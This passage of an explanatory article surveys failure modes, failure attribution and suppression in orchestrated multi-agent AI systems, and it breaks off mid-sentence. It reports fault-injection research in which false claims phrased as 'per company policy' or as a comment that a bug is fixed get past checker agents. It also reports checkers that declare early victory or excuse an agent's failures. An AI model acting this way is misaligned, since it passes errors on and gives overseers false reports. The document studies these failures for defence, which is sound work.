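# Failure modes and suppression mechanisms in orchestrated multi-agent AI systems

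## How an orchestrated system works and what suppression means

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language-model instances that work together on one task. In an orchestrated system, an orchestrator, which is either one of these instances or an ordinary program, divides the task, assigns the parts, combines the results and decides when to stop. The instances that do the parts are called subagents, or members. Each has its own instructions, tools (functions that a model can call, such as a web search) and context (the text that the model can take into account when it writes its next output).

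The main reason to divide work among several agents is that each context has limited space, and a model's answers tend to get worse as it fills. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), a guide from the developer of the Claude models, lists three situations in which several agents consistently do better than one: when material from one subtask clutters the context for the next, when subtasks can run in parallel, and when specialized agents with fewer tools choose among them more accurately. Outside these situations, the drawbacks of coordination usually outweigh its benefits. Anthropic has seen teams spend months on an elaborate multi-agent design and then get equivalent results by improving the prompts for a single agent.

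Every added member is also another component that can fail. A member can return false findings, an orchestrator can pick an irrelevant document, and two members can keep answering each other indefinitely. The usual remedy is suppression, meaning any mechanism that reduces or removes a component's influence. However, suppression can remove the only component able to do a certain job.

### The path of a request

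Anthropic's Research feature answers open-ended questions by searching the web and a user's own documents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes its design. When a user submits a question, a lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan outside its context. The plan could otherwise be lost, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The lead agent then splits the question into parts and creates a subagent for each.

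The wording of the lead agent's assignments affects how well the subagents divide the work. Anthropic at first let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every assignment needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

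Well-worded instructions do not help with a task that cannot be divided. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's run as a graph that links each step to the later steps that depend on it. A "bridge edge" is a link whose removal splits the graph in two, and it marks a point where a subagent can take over with little information from the earlier steps. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, three existing multi-agent methods running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 67% to 71%, while a single agent solved 77%. On AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday tasks, the single agent scored 54, and two of the three methods scored higher, at 60 and 66.

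The router is the part of an orchestrator that decides which member or model receives a task. Research creates subagents for each question, so it divides the question and assigns the parts in nearly one step. In systems with standing specialists, the router has to choose among them. A candidate is anything an orchestrator may choose from, whether a subagent, a tool, a document or a proposed answer. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that when a router passes events between agents and misclassifies or drops one, the system keeps running without acting on it. This is a silent failure, which means it produces no error signal when it happens.

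Once they have their assignments, the subagents in Research search independently, each with its own context. The lead agent starts three to five at a time, and each can use several tools at once, which together cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The summary keeps the orchestrator's context clear but hides how the subagent reached its findings, so a well-supported finding and a bad guess can look much the same. Details also get lost, because one subagent's discovery reaches another that needs it only if the orchestrator recognizes it as relevant and passes it on.

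Aggregation is the rule that combines several members' outputs into one. In Research, the lead agent does this by writing a synthesis, while other systems might take a majority vote. The lead agent then judges whether the findings suffice. If they don't, it creates more subagents or changes its strategy and repeats the cycle. Otherwise, it passes everything to a separate citation agent, which matches the claims in the report to their sources before the user gets the result.

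*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, whom to give a task, how members communicate, how to aggregate, and when to stop. In a collection of 84 works, current to 4 May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the stopping decision by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Stopping therefore probably depends more on prompts and fixed limits than the other four decisions do.

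### Costs and early errors

Anthropic reported in 2025 that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. In its January 2026 guide, it estimates that a multi-agent system uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. It is harder to tell how much of that gain came from dividing the labor, because token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens.

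Early versions of Anthropic's system created 50 subagents for simple queries and searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist, and their agents distracted each other with excessive updates. The system was handling three of Zhang's five decisions badly: when to create a subagent, when to stop and how to communicate. Anthropic responded mainly by improving the prompts, including adding rules that scale effort to the question. Under these rules, a simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research gets more than ten subagents.

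A rule in a prompt works only as far as the model follows it. Yuan and colleagues instead set fixed limits on every multi-agent method they tested, allowing at most four agents and preventing subagents from creating their own. An effective bound on a loop covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on a model deciding to stop. Anthropic's Research system, as the company described it, had a further weakness because its lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish. The lead agent could not steer them while they worked, and one slow search could hold up the whole system.

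Orchestrated systems have since grown much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* announces a Chinese model, released in April 2026, that can run up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps, up from 100 and 1,500 in the previous version. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 about 10,000 concurrent agents solved that problem in the mathematics of fluid flow in about 88 hours, using 2.7 million messages.

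### An example team

An invented team makes the quantities easier to follow. It is not a real system, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple. It answers questions from small businesses, 1,000 tasks a day, and consists of an orchestrator and five members:

- Searchers A, B and C look for information on every task. A and B run on the same underlying model, C on a different one.
- A tax specialist has instructions and documents that the others lack. Only 2% of tasks need it, which makes 20 a day.
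- A checker examines every draft answer before the orchestrator sends it.

Searchers A and B form a clone group, meaning that they run on the same model and therefore tend to make the same mistakes. If both misread a rule in the same way, they outvote C two to one, even though their two votes are hardly more evidence than one.

### Who can send messages to whom

A system's topology is the pattern of permitted messages between its agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines four topologies for systems with more than one agent. The table counts one link for each pair of agents that can exchange messages, regardless of direction.

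| Topology | Who is linked | Links for five members | Links for *n* members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each member to an aggregator, which collects the outputs | 5 | *n* |
| Centralized | The orchestrator to each member | 5 | *n* |
| Decentralized | Every member to every other, with no orchestrator | 10 | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator to each member, plus some pairs of members | 6 to 15 | *n* plus the number of linked pairs |

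Independent and centralized systems have the same number of links but differ in what sits at the hub. In the independent systems that Kim and colleagues built, the hub was an aggregator that joined the outputs together without comparing them. An orchestrator can compare members' answers, overrule them and send members back for another round. In those experiments, errors grew less under an orchestrator than in the independent design. But the orchestrator is a single point of failure, so if it halts, the whole system halts.

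Research and the example team are both centralized. A decentralized design would need only five more links for a team of five, but for Kimi's 300 members it would raise the number of links from 300 to 44,850. Each link can carry a message in every round, so letting members talk freely also gives them many more ways to distract one another.

### Sources of failure

Failures in these systems come from unreliable members, irrelevant candidates and feedback loops.

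An unreliable member returns wrong or unusable output too often for the task. Unreliability can be hard to detect in a checker. A verification agent may run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success, which Anthropic calls the "early victory problem." A checker told only to see whether the output is good will approve whatever it gets. If the checker in the example team approves all 1,000 drafts in a day, the number of approvals doesn't show whether the checker is broken or the drafts were fine.

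An irrelevant candidate is unrelated to the task but can still be chosen or distort the choice. In Anthropic's example, a customer support agent has to diagnose a technical fault. Looking up the order adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to its context, but the diagnosis needs only 50 to 100 of them. Tools cause the same problem, and an agent with 20 or more of them often struggles to pick the right one.

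In a feedback loop, output returns as input and sets off more work. One agent writes a finding, another reads it and adds a follow-up, the first responds to the follow-up, and the system keeps using tokens without getting closer to an answer. A checker can also cause a loop if it keeps rejecting drafts for a fault the writer cannot fix.

Any of these can start a cascade, in which one error spreads because later steps treat it as correct. Suppose searcher C reports last year's filing deadline. The orchestrator puts the date into the draft. The checker compares the draft with the searchers' findings, so it approves the date.

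### Forms of suppression

Suppression takes the form of filtering, down-weighting or halting, and each acts at its own points along the path of a request.

Filtering removes a candidate from consideration. The orchestrator can filter before assignment, when it lists the tools, documents or members to choose from, or after the members return their work, when it discards a finding before aggregation. The example team's router correctly filters out the tax specialist on 980 tasks a day.

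Down-weighting happens at aggregation. The member works as before, but the orchestrator gives its output less weight. For example, searchers A and B might get half a vote each, so that together they count as much as C. This saves no tokens, but it lets the operators keep comparing the member's answers with the others.

Halting stops a component or a loop. It can cut short a subagent mid-task, or end a loop when the orchestrator would have ordered another round. A halt can also apply across requests, as with a circuit breaker, which is a rule outside the component that cuts off calls to it after enough failures and later tests whether to restore it. Whatever the system uses in place of the halted component or loop is the fallback. For a checking loop that reaches its limit of attempts, Anthropic suggests passing the case to a human or returning the best attempt with caveats. In Claw Groups,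 a preview feature of Kimi K2.6, the coordinator detects when an agent has failed or stalled and reassigns the task or generates new subtasks.

### Keeping a bad component, losing a good one

Any suppression rule can fail by keeping a bad component, whose errors continue to reach users, or by suppressing a good one. Engineers call halting a healthy component a false trip. A stricter rule keeps fewer bad components but suppresses more good ones.

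The same error limit can affect members of the example team unevenly. Suppose that each member gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that the operators learn of them the same day. A rule halts any member whose error rate for the day exceeds 10%. It would halt a searcher only after 101 errors in 1,000 tasks, which practically never happens at a true rate of 5%. It would halt the tax specialist after only three errors in 20 tasks. The chance of that is about 7.5% a day, so the rule would halt a healthy specialist about every 13 days. Raising the limit to 25% would reduce these false halts to about one every eight years, but it would also keep a searcher running that gets 200 tasks wrong every day.

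The two mistakes also leave different evidence. A bad searcher that stays in the team keeps producing wrong answers that someone can count, while a specialist that the rule has halted produces no answers at all. The searchers answer the tax questions in its place, perhaps fluently, and even if all 20 answers are wrong, the team's overall success rate falls by no more than two percentage points. If nobody scores the tax questions separately, the team has suffered a silent capability loss, meaning that it still has the ability but no longer uses it, and no alarm or visible drop in the overall scores reveals the loss.

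## Finding which component failed and how

Halting or down-weighting a component helps only if that component caused the failure. To diagnose a failed run, engineers record everything that happened, classify the failure, and locate the component and step responsible. They can test this diagnosis before acting on it by running the task again with one thing changed.

### Recording the run

A complete record of a run contains every message, tool call and change of state, but logs often contain only what each agent wrote, not what it read first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs that includes both what the agents read and what they wrote. Each step lists the acting agent, its complete input, its output, and the name, arguments, result and status of any tool call. Each run also includes the task, every agent's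 prompt and tools, and the system's code. A small program between the system and its models copied each request and response, so the agents needed no changes.

The inputs matter most for finding the exact step. When Chen and colleagues gave a model the full records, it identified the right member in 66% of failures and the right step in 30%. With only the outputs, it identified the right member in 54% and the right step in 17%. If searcher C in the example team answers a question about the wrong year, its output doesn't show whether C misread the assignment or the orchestrator gave it the wrong year.

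### Classifying the failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced the most widely used classification, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts closely read 150 records from five multi-agent frameworks, spending more than 20 hours each, and grouped the failures they saw rather than starting from a fixed list. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. The percentages below come from the latest version of the paper, because earlier versions give different ones.

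| Category | Mode | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | 1.1 Disobey task specification | A member ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | 1.2 Disobey role specification | A member acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | The system redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent context disappears and the system returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
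| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | The system doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.4%) | 2.1 Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | A member acts on unclear information | 6.8% |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | 2.4 Information withholding | A member doesn't pass on something that others need | 0.85% |
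| | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | A member disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | A member reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it | 8.2% |
| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place but reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

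One run can contain several failures, and the shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of all labeled failures. Step repetition and missed stopping conditions together make up 28%, so poor loop control is one of the largest problems in the data. MAST focuses on failures that better system design could reduce, and it has no failure mode for invented facts.

To test the definitions, three experts independently labeled 15 runs in three rounds of five, revising the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but it comes from few runs, labeled by people who had just resolved their disagreements. On two systems not used to build MAST, the experts' kappa was 0.79.

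Cemri and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model label a larger collection of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, at an average cost of $1.80 a run. When compared with the experts, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. These figures are more informative than its 94% accuracy, because most modes are absent from most runs. Together, the three figures imply that only about 16% of the correct labels were positive, so an annotator that never reported a failure would have been about 84% accurate. The model's kappa was 0.77 with labeled examples in the prompt and 0.58 without them.

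The frameworks in the study failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. These rates come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet running in 2024 and 2025 frameworks, on benchmarks of differing difficulty. In TraceElephant, 220 of 380 runs (58%) failed. Yuan and colleagues ran three multi-agent methods on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and these failed on 29% to 33% of hard command-line tasks. The tasks differ too much for these numbers to measure progress, but the 2025 rates are a poor basis for predicting how a current system will perform.

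How common each failure mode is also depends on the system. With the same model and programming tasks, the MetaGPT framework had 60% to 68% fewer failures than the ChatDev framework in MAST's first two categories, but 1.56 times as many in verification. A team therefore needs to count failures in its own runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends also deriving the categories from those runs, and cites a method in which engineers read at least 100 runs, note the first upstream failure in each, and group their notes into 5 to 10 themes.

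### Locating the member and step

A MAST label identifies a type of mistake but does not show that it caused the failure. Among about 30 ChatDev runs, incorrect verification occurred in 20% of the successful runs and 25% of the failed ones. Missed stopping conditions occurred in 10% of the failed runs and none of the successful ones. *MASIF* (2026) treats errors that do not decide the outcome as evidence of how a system absorbs or spreads mistakes.

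Locating the cause is harder than naming the type because it requires knowing what would have happened without the mistake. The same symptom can also have several origins. If the orchestrator acts without a fact it needs, a searcher may have withheld it, the orchestrator may have ignored it, or it may have dropped out of the context. Each origin needs a different repair. Early mistakes also often surface late. In Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, Chen and colleagues' method found the right step for 52% of failures that began in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those that began in the first third.

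Researchers measure automatic attribution mainly on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the responsible member and the decisive step in each run. In the 2025 study that introduced the benchmark, the best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the member and 14.2% in identifying the step, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Later that year, Ma and colleagues published a method that identified the step with 36.2% accuracy. *DeFA* (2026) includes results for three models using a simple method that shows a model the run one step at a time. The models found the exact step 22% to 27% of the time and came within three steps about 60% of the time.

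| Benchmark and method | Right member | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in the study that introduced it | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, one step at a time, in *DeFA* | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, full record and reruns, correct answer unknown | 60.6% | 27.6% |

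Accuracy by member is higher partly because it is a coarser measure. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one member can act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still identify the right member. Even so, if a system halted the member identified by the best of these methods, it would halt the wrong one after a third of failures. In live use, where nobody yet knows the correct answer, it would halt the wrong one about 40% of the time.

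Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps they thought caused failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56% were marked by just one expert. One expert might expect the system to search the web first, for example, while another accepts an attempt to write code. The paper concludes that benchmarks with a single correct answer understate how well models attribute failures. It instead scored models on how closely their ranking of suspect steps matched the experts', with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-designed systems, compared with 0.13 for random guessing, and combining it with GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B raised the score to 0.50.

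This is good evidence that the benchmarks understate the models' ability, but it doesn't make automatic suppression safer. If experts disagree about which step caused a failure, a single label is weak grounds for halting an agent. A ranked list of steps is more useful to an engineer, who can start with the ones that several judges picked.

Several members can also be at fault at once. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a benchmark, BLAME, that counts an answer as correct only if it identifies the exact set of faulty agents. The example team has an orchestrator and five members, so there are 63 possible sets.

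Training a model specifically for attribution may help. *AgenTracer* presents a small model that beat much larger general ones on Who&When by up to 18%, although Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the published performance of this method or three others. More training data is now available in *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then injecting one error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that *Who&When Pro* includes only injected errors that turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is known. Errors that occur naturally may be harder to spot than injected ones.

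### Testing a suspected cause

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished run. They propose restoring a saved state from the middle of the run, changing only the suspected mistake, and letting the system continue. If the failure disappears, the mistake probably mattered. Chen and colleagues similarly tested up to three suspected steps per run, watching the three steps after each change. This raised their accuracy in identifying the step responsible from 30.3% to 33.3%.

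The test works only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a test environment where tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. They restored 24 saved states and compared what followed with the live run. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 differed, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Copies restored from the same state matched each other, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. Saving the position removed every difference.

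In that experiment the final grades never changed, and the effect on a system run by models is unknown. Still, it takes little effort for engineers to rerun the task once with nothing changed and check whether it still follows the original. Where a model's provider doesn't allow exact repetition, they have to run the changed and unchanged versions several times each and compare how often they fail. They also have to restart from a point before any damage was done, because correcting a member's message doesn't restore a file it has already overwritten.

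### When the orchestrator is at fault

The orchestrator's own errors are easy to overlook because it judges the members' work. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran four systems, for in-depth research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. They sorted the failures by hand, assigning planning and routing errors to the orchestrator and tool-use errors to the members. On average, the orchestrator caused 67.7% of the failures, ranging from 64% in web browsing to 79% in retrieval.

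In TraceElephant, orchestrators and planners caused only 18% to 29% of failures, and about half came from members that browsed the web or edited code. Differences in the systems and labeling rules probably explain much of the gap. Zhu and colleagues also note that an orchestrator often tries to make up for a member's error. If it then loses track of the task, the failure is attributed to the orchestrator even though a member made the first error. The 67.7% figure therefore probably overstates how often failures begin with the orchestrator, and it describes one older model. Even the lower figures are high enough that any diagnosis should consider the orchestrator.

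A faulty orchestrator can make working members appear faulty. Suppose the example team's orchestrator garbles the question in 80 of the day's 1,000 tasks. Each of the three searchers answers the wrong question in those 80 tasks and makes errors at its usual 5% rate in the other 920, which adds 46 errors for a total of 126, or 12.6%. The rule from the previous section, which halts any member above 10%, would halt all three searchers and leave the orchestrator running.

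The pattern of errors points to the orchestrator. If searchers A and C made errors independently at 5%, both would be wrong on the same task only two or three times a day. Here both are wrong on about 82 tasks, although they run on different models. This suggests a shared cause, most likely the orchestrator's assignments. Engineers can confirm it by replacing the members' outputs with correct ones. If the final answer is still wrong, the fault lies in the orchestrator or in a later step. Zhu and colleagues used correct outputs in this way to study how an orchestrator behaves without its members' errors.

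An orchestrator should therefore not be the only judge of its own failures. Known correct answers and programs that check results are better evidence than its judgment, and the records should come from the saved requests rather than the orchestrator's summaries. A separate model can help, but it can also be biased. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested models that decide whether an agent failed a software task through its own fault or because the task was defective. The best, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox for running code, agreed with people at a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between people. Weaker models tended to attribute failures to the task and produce plausible excuses for the agent. Asking the same model again is unlikely to remove this kind of bias.

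Replacing the orchestrator with a model that reasons more isn't a reliable fix either. Zhu and colleagues tested 2025 models as orchestrators on 679 synthetic tasks. GPT-5 completed 12% of the tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, completed 44%. Lowering GPT-5's reasoning effort raised its share of correct steps from 25% to 30% and cut its token use by about 69%. Newer models may behave differently, so a team has to test a candidate as orchestrator.

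### A wrongly blamed checker

Suppose a customer asks the example team what it costs to register a change of business address. The fee is $45 this year and was $35 last year. The record of the failed run looks like this:

| Step | Component | What it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | The customer's question | Asked all three searchers for this year's fee |
| 2 | Searcher A | The assignment | Found the form but no fee |
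| 3 | Searcher B | The assignment | Found the form but no fee |
| 4 | Searcher C | The assignment | Reported $35 from a page about last year's fees |
| 5 | Orchestrator | The three findings | Wrote a draft with $35 |
| 6 | Checker | The draft and the findings | Approved, because the draft matched C's finding |

The orchestrator then sends the draft unchanged. In MAST's terms, the verification was incomplete and C disobeyed the task specification, since the assignment asked for this year's fee. Both labels are right, but they are not enough to determine which component to repair.

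The engineers restore the state before step 4 and change C's finding to $45. The answer comes out right. They then restore the state before step 6, leaving the $35 in place, and give the checker the page that C used. The checker notices the date and rejects the draft. Either change would have prevented the failure.

Who to blame now depends on the definition. Who&When looks for the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success, which is C's at step 4. Chen and colleagues ask when failure became inevitable, and they blame a checker that misses an error it was responsible for catching. They would blame step 6 if the checker was told to verify every figure against its source, but C if the checker was told only to compare the draft with the findings. The record therefore has to include the checker's instructions.

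Suppose the operators skip all this and blame whichever component acted last before the answer went out. They will blame the checker for every wrong answer that reaches a customer, because each one passed the checker, however many others it stopped. If C gives 50 wrong answers a day, 40 of them get into drafts, and the checker catches 30 of those, the operators will count 10 failures against the checker and none against C.

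If the operators halt the checker, all 40 daily errors will reach customers, up from 10. Halting C would prevent these errors, but C is the only searcher that doesn't share a model with another, so the team would lose its one independent check on A and B. It would be better to keep both components, tell C to confirm the date of its sources, and give the checker those sources. If the operators stay with their rule, they will blame the orchestrator next, because it will be the last component to act once the checker is gone.

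## Measuring how far one unreliable member's error spreads

The damage a faulty member's errors do depends on how many later steps rely on its work and how many of those errors another component catches and repairs. Identifying the faulty member doesn't measure this damage.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and an error in any of them ruins the result. All ten succeed with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a checker after each step catches and repairs four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, and a checker that repairs a share *c* of the errors, the formula is:

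P(success) = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

One unreliable member can cause most of a system's failures. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 80%, the whole task succeeds 73% of the time. Adding a checker to the weak step alone raises this to 88%, while adding checkers to only the other nine raises it to 79%.

Checkers also make mistakes. If the checker in the first example spoils 1% of the correct results by trying to repair them, the chance of success falls from 90% to 82%.

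All these estimates assume that errors at different steps are independent and that the checker misses errors at random. Real errors often share a cause and fall on the same tasks. If the same 5% of tasks broke every step, all ten steps would succeed on the other 95%, and the 60% estimate would be far too low. The 90% estimate can be too high, because a checker tends to miss the same kind of error every time, especially if it runs on the same model as the member it checks. If it catches every wrong figure but no omissions, and half of the errors are omissions, the chance of success is 78%.

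In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and record where each error entered and what happened to it. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible after a further 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, a message or tool result contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Some component flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

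The agents in these runs often had the information they needed but didn't use it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents repair errors. Measuring that requires a set of runs that all contain an error, whether or not they fail.

### Fault injection

Fault injection produces such a set by deliberately introducing a known error. Engineers run some tasks normally and note which ones the system solves. They then rerun the same tasks with one change, such as replacing a correct $45 in searcher C's finding with $35, and compare the results.

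Researchers can inject faults at several points in a multi-agent system. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) defined 15 types of fault and injected them by changing a prompt before the run, intercepting and rewriting a member's output, and duplicating or misdirecting messages. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can alter model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. The tool records matching traces of the normal and altered runs, but engineers have to compare the two themselves.

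The usual measure is the share of previously solved tasks that the system still solves with the fault, which Jia and colleagues call the robustness score. If the example team solves 900 of 1,000 tasks normally and 720 of those 900 with the fault, its score is 80%. The score leaves out the other 100 tasks because the team failed them even without the fault. Models vary from run to run, so some of the 900 would also fail in a second normal run. Jia and colleagues ran each task only once, so small differences between their scores mean little.

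Because a single score doesn't show why a system failed, Jia and colleagues also measured how often a system reacted to the fault, how often the reaction fixed it, and how often the task then succeeded. When tool calls were faulty, their systems reacted in at least 85% of cases and fixed every fault they reacted to, but in some settings little more than 61% of those tasks succeeded. An error can affect other work before the system fixes it, so a repair is weaker evidence than a correct final answer.

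### Members that return wrong content

The first broad comparison of structures dates from 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one member at a time faulty in six systems that wrote programs, solved arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged texts. They either rewrote the member's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages with wrong ones.

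Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each member hands its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat systems, where members talk as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical systems. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to their judge or evaluator, which compared several members' answers to the same subtask.

Subtle errors, such as code that ran but did the wrong thing, lowered scores more than obvious ones, such as broken syntax. In one test, three of the systems did better when the share of wrong lines in a faulty message rose from 40% to 60%, because the other members noticed the errors and asked for corrections. A few systems scored higher with injected errors than without them, because the request for a correction also led the member to fix an older mistake. A team that injects only obvious errors will therefore overestimate how well its system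 handles errors.

Huang and colleagues also compared faulty members in different roles in two systems. In both, the score was lower when the faulty member handed out tasks than when it carried them out (25.3 against 29.3 in one system and 22.0 against 26.8 in the other).

Kim and colleagues compared how naturally occurring errors, rather than injected ones, spread in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure with equal token budgets. Their best-known figures are an error amplification of 17.2 for independent members and 4.4 under a central orchestrator. These figures can't be multiples of the error rate, because a single agent failed on 53% of the tasks and either multiple of that would exceed 100%.

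The figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the run records, of the extra work that results when coordination between agents fails. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level ratio, the multi-agent system's error rate divided by a single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of the table shows this ratio recalculated from the average success rates over all six benchmarks.

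| Structure | Trace-level amplification | Average success rate | Error rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Independent members do clearly worse than the other structures, but only by about a fifth. The other structures fail about as often as a single agent. The trace-level figure also did not predict performance on its own once the study's statistical model accounted for the other measures of coordination. Using the figure to estimate wrong answers is therefore misleading, though it is useful for estimating wasted work.

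The systems differed more in the kinds of error they made than in their total errors. Independent members omitted previously established information at a rate of 24.1%, and centralized systems at 8.3%. Contradiction rates were 16.8% for independent members and 9.1% for centralized systems. The coordination failure rate was 12.4% in the hybrid structure and 1.8% in the centralized one.

Newer models still do badly in a chain. Jia and colleagues injected plans that could not work, such as ones that relied on tools that didn't exist. MetaGPT, a programming system in which each role builds on the previous one's output, scored 56% for robustness with GPT-5 and 44% with DeepSeek-V3. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends faulty answers back for correction, scored above 89% with both models. The two systems did different tasks, so their structures may not explain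 the whole gap.

### Checkers that accept too much

Table-Critic lost most of this protection when Jia and colleagues told its judge to trust the answering member unconditionally. After they inserted errors into that member's reasoning, the system still solved 70.61% of the tasks it had solved before when it ran on DeepSeek-V3, but only 6.32% when it ran on GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-5 followed the instruction and passed the errors on, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway.

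The stronger model did better when no one told the agents to trust the false statements. When Jia and colleagues inserted such statements into MetaGPT's messages without that instruction, GPT-5 kept a score of 45% and DeepSeek-V3 only 23%. GPT-5 was better at noticing errors and also better at obeying an order not to look for them. A mistake in a checker's prompt can therefore do more harm after an upgrade to a better model, so operators should repeat their fault tests whenever they change the prompt or the model.

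The wording of a message can make a checker behave as if an operator had told it to trust the sender. Huang and colleagues found that a code comment saying the bug had been fixed could lead all six of their systems to accept code that was still wrong. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) injected false claims into messages in six common frameworks. The claims rarely made it into the final result when stated plainly, but in five of the six frameworks they did so in 85% to 100% of runs when presented with phrases such as "per company policy".

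Telling members explicitly to be skeptical helped in the older experiments. Huang and colleagues tested two defenses in a linear multi-agent system for programming, where injected errors had lowered the score from 76.2 to 40.9. Telling every member to challenge what it received raised the score to 72.0, adding an inspector that read and corrected every message raised it to 67.7, and using both raised it to 73.8. Xie and colleagues had less success with a related method, in which members only reviewed their own output before sending it. The false claims with an official tone still got through in most runs.

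### Missing content and silent failures

A member can do its work correctly and the task can still fail, because the message with the result arrives late, incomplete or not at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied such faults in more than 29,000 runs. They used 100 tasks from online shopping, website administration, discussion forums, software engineering and office work, with three recent models and three workflows:

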